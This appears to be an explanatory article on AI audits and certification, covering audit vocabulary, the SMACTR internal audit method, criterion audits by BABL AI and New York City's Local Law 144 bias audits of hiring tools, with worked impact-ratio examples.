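# Structured AI audits and certification standards

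## What an AI audit is and how it differs from testing and certification

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. The practice borrows heavily from financial auditing, where an outside accountant examines a company's books so that investors do not have to. In the 2020s lawmakers began to call for similar audits of AI. New York City requires a yearly audit of software that helps employers pick job applicants, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms.

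Hiring software helps show what people want from an audit. Workday, an American company, sells recruitment software with AI features that match résumés to job postings. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, job applicants allege that these features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reported the plaintiff's complaint that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, while Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

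If an outsider could inspect such a tool, an employer thinking of buying it would want assurance that its scores track something relevant to the job and that using them will not lead to a lawsuit. A rejected applicant would want to know whether people of her age or race had the same chance as equally qualified rivals for the job she applied for. A regulator would ask whether the employer had met its legal duties, which are fairly specific in New York City. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, to post a summary of the results and to notify candidates.

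One examination will rarely satisfy all three. Even "the tool" is hard to define. In its court filings, Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that each of more than 11,500 customers switches them on and configures them for itself. An auditor first has to decide what to examine, and for whom.

### The parts of an audit

BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring software, published *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit*, a report on the hiring platform Harver, in November 2025 to meet New York's bias-audit requirement. The report has all the parts that any audit needs.

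| Part | Meaning | In the Harver audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whoever gathers the evidence and reaches the conclusion | BABL AI |
| Auditee | The organisation under examination | Harver |
| Users | The people who rely on the result | Employers, applicants, the city |
| Subject matter | The thing under examination | Harver's statements about its platform |
| Criteria | The written requirements that the auditor applies | BABL AI's list of requirements for the bias audit |
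| Evidence | Verifiable facts and records that bear on the criteria | The material behind Harver's statements |
| Conclusion | The overall result, after the auditor has weighed every finding | BABL AI's opinion |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines most of this vocabulary in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). A *finding* is the result of comparing evidence with one of the criteria, and a *nonconformity* is a finding that the auditee has not met a requirement. ISO also distinguishes the auditee from the *audit client*, the person or organisation that requests the audit. They are often the same, which is awkward because the company being audited then also pays the auditor.

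The Harver report covers less than its title might suggest. BABL AI's auditors set out to establish whether Harver's statements about its software were free from material misstatement, so they did not examine everything the software does. They left out the notices to candidates and declined to determine whether Local Law 144 applies to the platform. BABL AI's *Eightfold Bias Audit Summary*, on another vendor's hiring tool, has the same limits in almost the same words. A buyer who takes either document to mean "this product complies with the law" has read too much into it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the auditing profession's term for this problem, the "expectations gap", which means that the public believes audits guarantee more than auditors have agreed to check.

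Accountants distinguish three parties: the responsible party, which answers for the subject matter; the users; and the practitioner, who does the checking. *Three-party relationship*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW), explains how this works under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements. Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. If the report will go on a public website, the practitioner should take the job only if a typical user is identifiable, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the criteria suit the purpose. This condition is harder to meet for a résumé screener than for a set of accounts, because the buyer and the rejected applicant are both typical users and need different criteria.

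### Who audits, and how sure the auditor is

People also sort audits into first-, second- and third-party, according to the auditor's stake in the result. Harver would conduct a first-party audit if its own staff checked the platform against company policy. An employer would conduct a second-party audit if it examined Harver before signing a contract. BABL AI's audit is third-party because the firm neither supplies the platform nor hires through it.

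An outside consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard. ISO's auditing guidelines class regulators' audits as third-party, but the vocabulary standard lists regulators who protect consumers among the bodies that represent users, which makes their checks second-party. Because these labels can be ambiguous, it also helps to ask what the auditor stands to gain or lose.

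*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that an audit conclusion gives the people who rely on it. Professional auditors offer two standard levels, neither of which amounts to certainty. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* distinguishes them by the form of the conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the practitioner collects enough evidence to state positively that the company's claim is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner runs fewer tests or draws smaller samples, and concludes only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. BABL AI sought reasonable assurance in the Harver audit. The usual example of limited assurance is the half-year review of a listed company's accounts, in which the auditor mostly questions managers and compares the figures with what past results would predict.

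A half-year review can afford to be light because the same auditor has recently examined the books in full, and because double-entry bookkeeping makes many errors visible. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has worked out on a spreadsheet. There, questions and comparisons give much less comfort, since there is no ledger to reconcile and perhaps no history to compare with. Bias figures for a hiring tool look a good deal more like the spreadsheet. The words "limited assurance" on an AI report could therefore cover anything from solid work to very little, and the reader has to look at which procedures the auditor performed. (For developers of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels.)

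### Testing, red-teaming and impact assessment

Much of what is called AI auditing is *evaluation*, which Brundage and colleagues define as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or its developer. An engineer who runs 10,000 résumés through a screening tool and tabulates the scores by sex has evaluated it. However good the results are, someone must compare them with a requirement to reach a verdict. Auditors use evaluations as evidence, much as a building inspector uses a strength test on concrete.

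*Red-teaming* is a kind of evaluation in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, for example by hiding text in a résumé to raise its ranking. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves little, because the next attacker may have more skill or time. Brundage and colleagues include red-teaming among an auditor's methods, alongside interviews and a review of internal documents.

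An *impact assessment* examines what could go wrong for the people a system might affect. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which proposes audits modelled on financial ones, distinguishes impact assessments from audits by their output. An impact assessment can end in an open-ended list of risks ranked by importance, and the organisation usually writes it in-house. An audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that people outside the organisation can act on it.

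The same paper also discusses the loosest use of the word "audit". Journalists and researchers have probed many deployed systems without the company's cooperation or access to its internals. The journalists mostly call this work analysis or investigation, but the academic literature cites it as exemplary auditing. The work is useful because publicity can force a company to fix a flaw it would rather ignore. But its purpose is to expose problems, whereas a financial audit is meant to assure people who must rely on the accounts. An investigation that finds nothing does not provide that kind of assurance.

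Even academics have not agreed on what "audit" means. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, gathered 4,259 documents on AI auditing and studied the 58 that looked beyond the model to how the parts of a system work together. About two-thirds of those 58 proposed or conceptualised a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. The researchers also note that work called an "AI audit" often lacks independent oversight, which other industries treat as basic.

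### From standard to certificate

An audit produces a conclusion. *Certification* is a further step in which a third party states in writing that the subject meets specified requirements, usually for a fixed period. When a company makes that statement about its own product, the ISO/IEC term is *declaration*. *Conformity assessment* is the general term for any procedure that shows whether something meets its requirements.

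A certificate normally involves several parties. A standards body writes the requirements, and an auditor gathers evidence and compares it with them. A certification body, which often employs the auditor, reviews the findings and decides whether to issue the certificate. An *accreditation* body checks that the certification body is competent, impartial and consistent, and then vouches for it. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, can be issued this way, and the EU has its own version of the arrangement for high-risk AI systems. The arrangement allows a buyer to trust a certificate without knowing the auditor.

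After issuing a certificate, the certification body repeats some of its checks, which the standard calls surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation does not provide an absolute basis for trust either. An accreditation body may get its authority from government, but ISO/IEC's vocabulary also allows that authority to come from contracts or market acceptance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes this problem as a "regress of mistrust", a phrase from the auditing scholar Michael Power, in which each new layer of checking shifts the need for trust to the checkers.

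The same paper, which draws on its authors' work as auditors under New York City's law on hiring tools, describes an industry without agreed standards or official certification bodies. A case study on the UK government's website, *BABL AI*, classes the firm's work on hiring tools as compliance audits, certifications and bias audits. That may be a fair description of the service, but it also means a buyer who sees "certified" on a vendor's website learns little about whether anyone has checked the certifier.

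### Why AI strains the model

AI auditors often have to set some of their own criteria, whereas financial auditors work with accounting rules that took decades to settle. Local Law 144, for example, explicitly requires only a calculation of how the tool treats different groups. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* derives a longer list of requirements from the same law, adding that the vendor must have someone accountable for bias and must have assessed the risks. An auditor who did only the calculation and one who used the longer list would both deliver a "bias audit". Even the calculation depends on whether a candidate counts as selected when she gets an interview or only when she gets the job, and the two definitions can produce different results for the same tool.

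An AI tool's behaviour is also statistical. The law's main measure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 160 of 1,000 women. The rates are 20% and 16%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. At a small employer, where the tool again advances 20% of the men but only 20 women apply, the ratio is 1.0 if it advances four women and 0.75 if it advances three, so a single résumé can change the result from parity to a figure that looks like discrimination. An auditor can report how a tool behaved on a given set of applicants, and with what uncertainty, but cannot guarantee how it will treat the next one.

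A third strain comes from the way companies assemble AI products. A few large developers supply general-purpose models that other firms build into many applications, and a fault may arise only when the two are combined. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* gives a hiring example: an interface splits a ranking of candidates into pages, and recruiters mostly contact the people on page one. Small differences in score then become large differences in outcome, which an auditor who looked only at the scores would miss. Aircraft auditors guard against such faults by testing the whole system. In AI, by contrast, Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57% of the available measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company that builds on another company's frontier model is fully credible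 only if an auditor has examined that model as well.

An AI product can also change after its audit, unlike a company's accounts for last year. A vendor can retrain its screening tool the following week, its model supplier can ship an update, and any customer can change the settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want auditors to write down the assumptions behind each conclusion, and to let the conclusion lapse once a key assumption no longer holds. Under a yearly audit requirement like New York's, nobody has to check the tool for many months between audits.

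## Audits that follow a system through its development

A yearly audit like New York's examines a tool that employers already use, so a fault may affect thousands of applicants before an auditor finds it. A company's own staff can examine a tool much earlier. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for doing this, called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, and their paper was an early attempt to define a procedure for internal AI audits.

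Raji and colleagues argue for internal auditors mainly because employees have more access. An outside auditor can often do little more than send inputs to a system and study the outputs, since companies protect training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Employees can see both, and they can intervene before launch or advise the company to abandon the product. But they share an employer with the people they audit, which Raji and colleagues admit makes it hard to stay objective.

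Raji and colleagues use the company's own AI principles as the audit criteria because the industry has no universal standards. They acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. Much of the method therefore involves working out what a word like "fairness" requires of a particular product.

| Stage | Question | Who does the work | Main documents | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
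| Scoping | What is the system for, and whom could it harm? | Auditors and an ethics review board, using the product team's plans | Ethical review, social impact assessment | A use that conflicts with the company's principles |
| Mapping | Who builds the system, and how do its parts fit together? | Auditors, who interview engineers and product staff | Stakeholder map, system map, interview notes | Teams that do not cooperate |
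| Artifact collection | Is the record of development complete? | The product team supplies documents and auditors check them | Checklist, model cards, datasheets | Missing documents |
| Testing | Where does the system fall short of the principles? | Auditors | Test results, ethical risk chart | No ranking of failures to guide the tests |
| Reflection | Should the company launch the system, change it or drop it? | Auditors and engineers, who advise the leadership | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report | Risks that the team cannot reduce |

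### Two invented cases

Raji and colleagues explain the stages through a fictional consultancy, Company X, which has committed to principles on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. Another, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. Both cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate the procedure but are not evidence that it prevents harm.

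During scoping, the auditors read the client's request, list the intended uses and look for similar products inside and outside the company, but they barely examine the system itself. The worst harm they foresee from the photo booth is inconvenience or customers feeling excluded, while for the screening tool it is the death of a child or the separation of a family. The ethics review board should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. Raji and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers, once they have a preliminary view, whether they might have reason to regret it later.

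In the mapping stage, auditors find out who made which decision. They interview staff because a dataset or model that seems right to the team that chose it can still cause problems when combined with another team's choice. The interviews should also reveal value judgements built into technical settings. If the screening tool raises too many false alarms, it overwhelms social workers and may break up families that could have recovered. If it misses cases, children may be injured or die. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, and developers can't decide which matters more from accuracy figures alone. The smile detector has a less obvious version of this problem, since it may not work for people with autism or people whose culture treats a photograph as a formal occasion.

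The auditors then collect documents, including two types that researchers designed for this purpose. A *model card* describes how developers built a model, what they assumed and how well it performs for different groups. A *datasheet* describes a dataset's source and how it was collected. For the smile detector, the datasheet covers CelebA, a collection of face images. CelebA has a fairly even balance of women and men, but nearly 78% of the people are 45 or younger, so a detector trained on it has far fewer examples of older faces. The model card covers a different risk, that someone may take a smile as proof of happiness.

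The audit review cannot begin until the checklist of documents is complete. If any are missing, the auditors can write them or make the product team write them after the fact. But a justification that a team writes for its auditor is weaker evidence than one it wrote when it made the decision.

Testing is mostly adversarial, meaning the auditors choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. They would run the child-abuse tool on varied profiles and change details that correlate with race or income, to see whether this affects the scores. They would show the smile detector images designed to confuse it. In the worked example, the detector performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk.

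In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. Company X could retrain the smile detector on more diverse faces, leave the automatic trigger off by default, ask customers for permission on the screen and explain how it stores their photographs. It could then approve the product with some confidence. The child-abuse tool might stall at this point, or the company might cancel it, if the team doubts it can make the fixes needed for such a risky use.

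The engineers will want to know how close to equal the error rates have to be, but Raji and colleagues have no answer. They point out that safety engineers usually define a level below which they tolerate a risk, and they hope AI ethics can develop something similar. Until then, a company that finds a difference of, say, five percentage points has to decide for itself whether that is fair. This is a major weakness in a method that is supposed to end in a conclusion, and later audits against written criteria are meant to address it.

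The most lasting product may be the *design history file*, an idea from the medical device industry. It collects documents from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions, and an outside auditor could also use it.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

SMACTR also uses *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), a method engineers apply to aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. A team lists the ways a design could fail, works out what each failure would cause, and decides which failures to deal with first. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for ethical risks in AI products. Auditors begin the analysis during mapping and use it to decide what to test. They revise it when the results come in and finish it during reflection.

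In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a priority number. Suppose the child-abuse tool sometimes confuses two families' records and flags the wrong one. The team might rate severity at 8 because social workers could remove a child, and difficulty of detection at 6 because caseworkers see only the final score. If it rates occurrence at 4, the priority number is 8 × 4 × 6 = 192.

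The company then adds a second identifier to each record and lets caseworkers see the information behind a score. Severity stays at 8, but the team lowers occurrence to 2 and difficulty of detection to 3, so the number falls to 8 × 2 × 3 = 48.

The scores are ordinal, which means that they only rank things. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so a product of such scores has no definite meaning as a quantity. We therefore can't conclude that the fix removed three-quarters of the risk.

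Even the ranking can depend on how someone numbered the scale. Suppose one failure scores 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 and another scores 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, so the second ranks higher. If the scale had assigned a 9 to the first failure's severity, its product would be 54 and the order would reverse, although neither failure has changed. Multiplication can also give a rare catastrophe a low rank. A death scored 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 would rank below a badly timed photograph scored 2 × 7 × 4 = 56. A sensible team therefore reviews every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

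The risk chart in SMACTR is cruder and in this respect safer. Auditors combine likelihood and severity into a rating of high, mid or low, and do not score detection. Their estimate of likelihood is still shaky, because it comes from how often the system fails in adversarial testing. Auditors choose the test inputs to cause failures, so the rate may be far from what ordinary users would see.

A team cannot score the risk of a failure that nobody has thought of. Raji and colleagues mention the criticism that governance based solely on risk failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis, and they want auditors to add open-ended "what if" questions. They also warn that people may use a system in ways its designers did not foresee.

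### Three later methods

Later methods use other criteria or are meant for other auditors. Galdon Clavell (2023) wrote *Checklist for AI Auditing* for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The Board published it, but the views are her own. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, issued its current AI Auditing Framework in September 2024 and has published a summary of it (IIA, 2024). *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) is for supreme audit institutions, the national bodies that audit how governments spend public money.

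| | Galdon Clavell | IIA | Brand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model card, system map, search for sources of bias, bias tests, optional adversarial audit, reports | Review of AI strategy and governance, then risks, then controls | Scope, question guide, documents, talks with the auditee, review of risk management, report, presentation |
| Roles | An auditor works back and forth with the developers | Internal auditors inform managers and the board | A mixed team of auditors, lawyers and technical experts examines a public body |
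| Evidence | Documents, interviews, training data, outputs, data from users | Policies, and controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity | Documents, answers to scored questions, access to the model where the risk is high |

Galdon Clavell shows auditors more precisely where bias can enter. She follows information from the world into data, through a sample and variables to predictions and decisions, and then back into the world. In hiring, for example, a firm's past recruits become training data, the tool ranks new applicants, a recruiter calls the people near the top, and the people hired may become the next training data.

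She accepts that an inspector may not have time for the whole route. The minimum is to define the groups that need protection, test the outputs, examine the training data and calculate fairness measures. Two simple measures are the *risk ratio*, which works like New York's impact ratio, and the *risk difference*, which subtracts one group's rate from another's. Selection rates of 20% and 16% have a ratio of 0.8 and differ by four percentage points. Rates of 2% and 1.6% have the same ratio but differ by only 0.4 points. An auditor who reports just one measure can make the same tool look better or worse, depending on which one they choose.

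The optional adversarial audit adds a check that SMACTR lacks. Once a system is in use, auditors study its effects independently by interviewing users, collecting data from them or creating fake profiles, which lets them see whether the company's answers were accurate and complete. Galdon Clavell also insists on a public report, with a plan for follow-up audits. Unlike financial auditors, her auditors propose fixes and monitor whether the company makes them.

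The checklist is long, and many of its questions can be answered yes or no, such as whether the company has documented its data sources or appointed a data protection officer. Raji and colleagues had warned that such questions encourage box-ticking, and preferred to ask engineers to describe how they assess a risk. But Galdon Clavell links most of her questions to articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which makes them much firmer criteria than a company's principles. She concedes that an audit of an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Auditors using SMACTR can raise that question early, as the child-abuse case illustrates.

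The IIA's framework starts from the organisation and builds on the profession's Three Lines Model, in which managers handle risks, specialists such as compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. SMACTR begins after someone has chosen a system to audit, whereas an internal auditor with a view of the whole organisation can find out which AI systems it uses and which deserve attention. The IIA's framework also involves the board, which has the power to act on a finding.

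The summary mentions a starter checklist for auditors to adapt to their own organisation, but no sequence of tests for a particular model. A company could therefore have sound policies and still run a biased tool. The IIA also wants auditors to help managers develop AI policies, which is in tension with auditing those policies later. Outsiders have trouble judging the criteria because the IIA restricts the full framework to its members.

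Brand and colleagues adapt the audit to government, where an agency often buys its AI from a supplier. Their auditors ask for the agency's purchasing specifications, the supplier's technical documents and access to both sides' data. Reviewing documents may be enough for a system with minimal risk, but a high-risk system requires an assessment of the model itself. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, Brand and colleagues adopt a scheme by Mökander and colleagues in which auditors examine the developer's governance, then the model and finally each application.

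Their question guide covers areas such as data, bias, robustness and human oversight, and auditors score each one from 1 ("critical") to 5 ("excellent"). The guide doesn't describe what evidence separates a 3 from a 4, so two careful auditors could disagree. The scores are also ordinal, so averaging them would have the same problem as the priority numbers in an FMEA.

Brand and colleagues tried the method on a Dutch foreign ministry system that supports decisions on short-stay visas. They worked from the government's public register of algorithms and did not contact the ministry, so they skipped the fourth of the method's seven steps. They found clear information about data sources, privacy and human oversight, but nothing about training data, bias tests or robustness. Their draft findings state that a formal risk assessment "is missing and needs to be conducted". This goes further than the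 evidence allows, because the ministry may well have an assessment that it did not include in a register meant for the general public. Brand and colleagues could have resolved this by asking the ministry.

Public auditors can draw on some practical experience. The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which Germany's federal audit office wrote with four counterparts, builds on pilot audits and earlier audits of ordinary software projects. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom describes the same work from the perspective of Norway's audit office and argues that auditors do not always need specialised knowledge of AI. They can ask whether an agency had a clear goal, or who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. They can also check whether developers tested the model on the data used to build it, which makes its performance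 look better than it is. The NAO, Britain's National Audit Office, now offers a catalogue and helper tool produced with the same four offices and Brazil's. It covers topics from governance and data to change control and monitoring in live use, so it extends past launch, where SMACTR mostly stops.

Some public audits of AI examine how well governments have prepared for it, rather than any individual system. SAI Israel (2026) reported in March that twelve national audit institutions had finished a parallel audit of this kind.

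### More proposals than audits

A review by Davis and colleagues, published in August 2026, provides some evidence that researchers are still mostly designing audits rather than carrying them out. Of the 58 documents they kept from 4,259, 38 (65.5%) propose a method rather than apply an existing one. The documents offer little common practice for an auditor to follow. They contain more than 28 different approaches and 33 qualities to assess, from robustness to trust, with an average of seven qualities per document. Fewer than 5% (two documents at most) refer to an established standard or certification.

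Over half of the documents name no explicit auditor role. Many describe joint work instead, with an average of three kinds of auditor per document. Joint work can be a good way to find faults. In one radiology audit that Davis and colleagues cite, a radiologist and a data scientist sit together for hours and read every case in which the AI failed. But when several people share the work, it is often unclear who leads it and who is responsible for the conclusion.

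These percentages cover only a narrow part of the field. The researchers searched six academic databases in November 2024, so the figures leave out the past two years. They kept only English-language documents and, because they focused on whole systems, excluded audits that only test a model for bias. They also excluded standards from ISO and the engineering body IEEE, partly because they could not get access to them. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that searches of this kind probably miss much of what companies and audit firms do. The review is good evidence that researchers have not settled on a method, but much weaker evidence about how often companies audit their systems.

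Nearly three-quarters of the 58 documents take an internal approach, and only about a quarter explicitly involve outside vendors. Davis and colleagues suggest that access may explain this, since developers and managers already have the data and model parameters that an auditor needs. Raji and colleagues gave the same reason in 2020 for relying on insiders. But insiders can lack access too when a product contains another company's model. The review also covers an audit of the drugmaker AstraZeneca's AI development, in which outside partners had supplied training data and models. This limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

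## Audits that check an AI system against written criteria

Under SMACTR, a company that finds a gap in error rates has to decide for itself whether the gap is fair. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Khoa Lam and five colleagues propose that AI auditors start from written rules instead, as financial auditors do. In their *criterion audit*, an independent outsider determines whether a system meets requirements that a law or published standard has already set. All six work for BABL AI, the firm that audited Harver, and they acknowledge a business interest in audits becoming common. BABL AI has used the method for New York City's bias audits since 2022, so they know the practical difficulties well.

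Lam and colleagues set four conditions for these audits. The criteria must be standardised and public, so that readers of a report can see what the auditor checked. The audit must measure compliance with a particular law or standard. Auditors need training and accreditation, and they must publish at least part of the results.

### From a legal requirement to criteria

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must at least test the hiring tool for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. A hiring practice has a *disparate impact* when it puts one group at a disadvantage, even if the employer applies the same rule to everyone and intends no harm.

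Before an auditor can say whether a vendor has tested for disparate impact, the vendor has to define which automated components make up "the tool", since it may sell several as a package. It also has to choose a dataset and explain why that dataset is appropriate. If customers can change settings that affect who gets through, the vendor has to list those settings and justify the defaults.

Lam and colleagues turn each question into a criterion, then break it into sub-criteria that specify the evidence. Their set for New York has 14 criteria: eight on the calculation, three on governance and three on risk assessment.

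| Criterion | One sub-criterion | What the auditee might submit | How the auditor might verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor defines and describes its dataset | The data fall within a year of the analysis | A description of the data and the database query behind it | Inspect the query and its results |
| The vendor discloses impact ratios for all disadvantaged groups | It justifies any ratio below 0.8 | The calculations, with error bars | Watch staff repeat the calculation |
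| Whoever is accountable for bias has clearly defined duties | That person or committee can influence product changes | A committee's charter | Interview members and read official messages |
| The risk assessment evaluates risks appropriately | It considers the viewpoints of several affected groups | The risk assessment | Interview the people who wrote it |

Lam and colleagues go beyond the law's explicit text on governance and risk because a calculation may be unreliable if nobody at the company is responsible for bias, or if nobody has considered how it might arise. This seems sensible, but it means another auditor could reasonably pass a vendor that BABL AI had failed.

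### Evidence, verification and verdict

The audit has five steps. First, the auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion, asking for more evidence if necessary. Third, the auditor verifies that the evidence is true. The auditor then publishes a report, which the auditee may review for factual errors before publication. Finally, the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

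The vendor therefore runs the bias tests and the auditor checks them, which Lam and colleagues call *indirect verification*. In a *direct assessment*, the auditor would test the system. They prefer verification partly because it is more efficient for companies with many algorithms, and partly because auditors who run their own tests then have to judge their own work. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. I would give that concession more weight because a vendor has more to gain from a flattering test than an auditor does, so much depends on how closely the auditor examines the vendor's choices.

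The report has to show whether the system met each criterion, and a system complies only if it meets all of them. Financial auditors use a finer scale. An *unqualified* opinion means the accounts are fairly presented, a *qualified* opinion means they are fair except for a stated problem, and an *adverse* opinion means they are not fair. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor explains why no opinion is possible. (Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act choose between "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".) Lam and colleagues want a similar scale for AI but acknowledge that the industry has not agreed on one. Without an agreed scale, if a vendor's calculations are sound but its risk assessment is two months out of date, one auditor might fail the system and another might issue a qualified opinion on the same evidence.

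A pass may also mean less than a buyer expects. Under BABL AI's criteria, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 can pass if the vendor discloses the ratio and adequately justifies it. The auditor has then confirmed that the vendor measured bias properly, but not that the tool is fair.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Vendors have no duties under the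 law, although some commission audits anyway.

The rules limit who can carry out the yearly audit. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) explain in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the auditor cannot be anyone who helps to use, develop or distribute the tool, or who works for an employer that wants to use it. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) also rules out the vendor's employees and anyone with a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer still hires the auditor. The auditor also has a lot of freedom because the rules leave open how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

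For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor must divide the number of people selected by the number who applied. This gives the *selection rate*. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the *scoring rate*, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratios.

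Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 applicants in group A and 90 of 300 in group B:

- Selection rate for group A: 40 / 200 = 0.20
- Selection rate for group B: 90 / 300 = 0.30
- Impact ratio for group A: 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

Applicants in group A advance at two-thirds the rate of those in group B. At group B's rate, 60 group A applicants would have advanced instead of 40.

Americans usually judge such figures by the *four-fifths rule*. Under federal guidelines quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group A would have needed a rate of 0.24, or 48 people, to reach that level. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with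 a ratio below four-fifths may be able to show that its selection method is relevant to the job, and one with a higher ratio can still lose a lawsuit.

The ratio also doesn't show whether chance could explain the difference, so BABL AI's criteria require a test of statistical significance. In the example, the two rates differ by about 2.5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 80 times. If the tool had selected 4 of 20 people in group A and 9 of 30 in group B, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the difference would be only 0.8 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

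New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, four-fifths or otherwise, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without violating that law. The law relies on publicity. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers are supposed to choose fairer tools because other people can see the figures and may sue.

To let outsiders make some sense of the result, the published summary must include the impact ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose demographic category is unknown, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Employers that break the law face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

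### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to search 391 employers' websites for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers about anything the students might have missed. They counted 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

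The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law's definition. An employer could also have emailed its notice to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs, or completed an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where outsiders find no audit but cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

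Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. The tools in the published audits may treat groups similarly, although several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

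Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad audit results. At $1,500 a day, the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more. A lawyer might well advise a client with a ratio of 0.67 to risk the fine. Wright and colleagues accept that this does not prove employers are hiding bad results. Even so, it makes the published ratios a poor guide to the tools in use.

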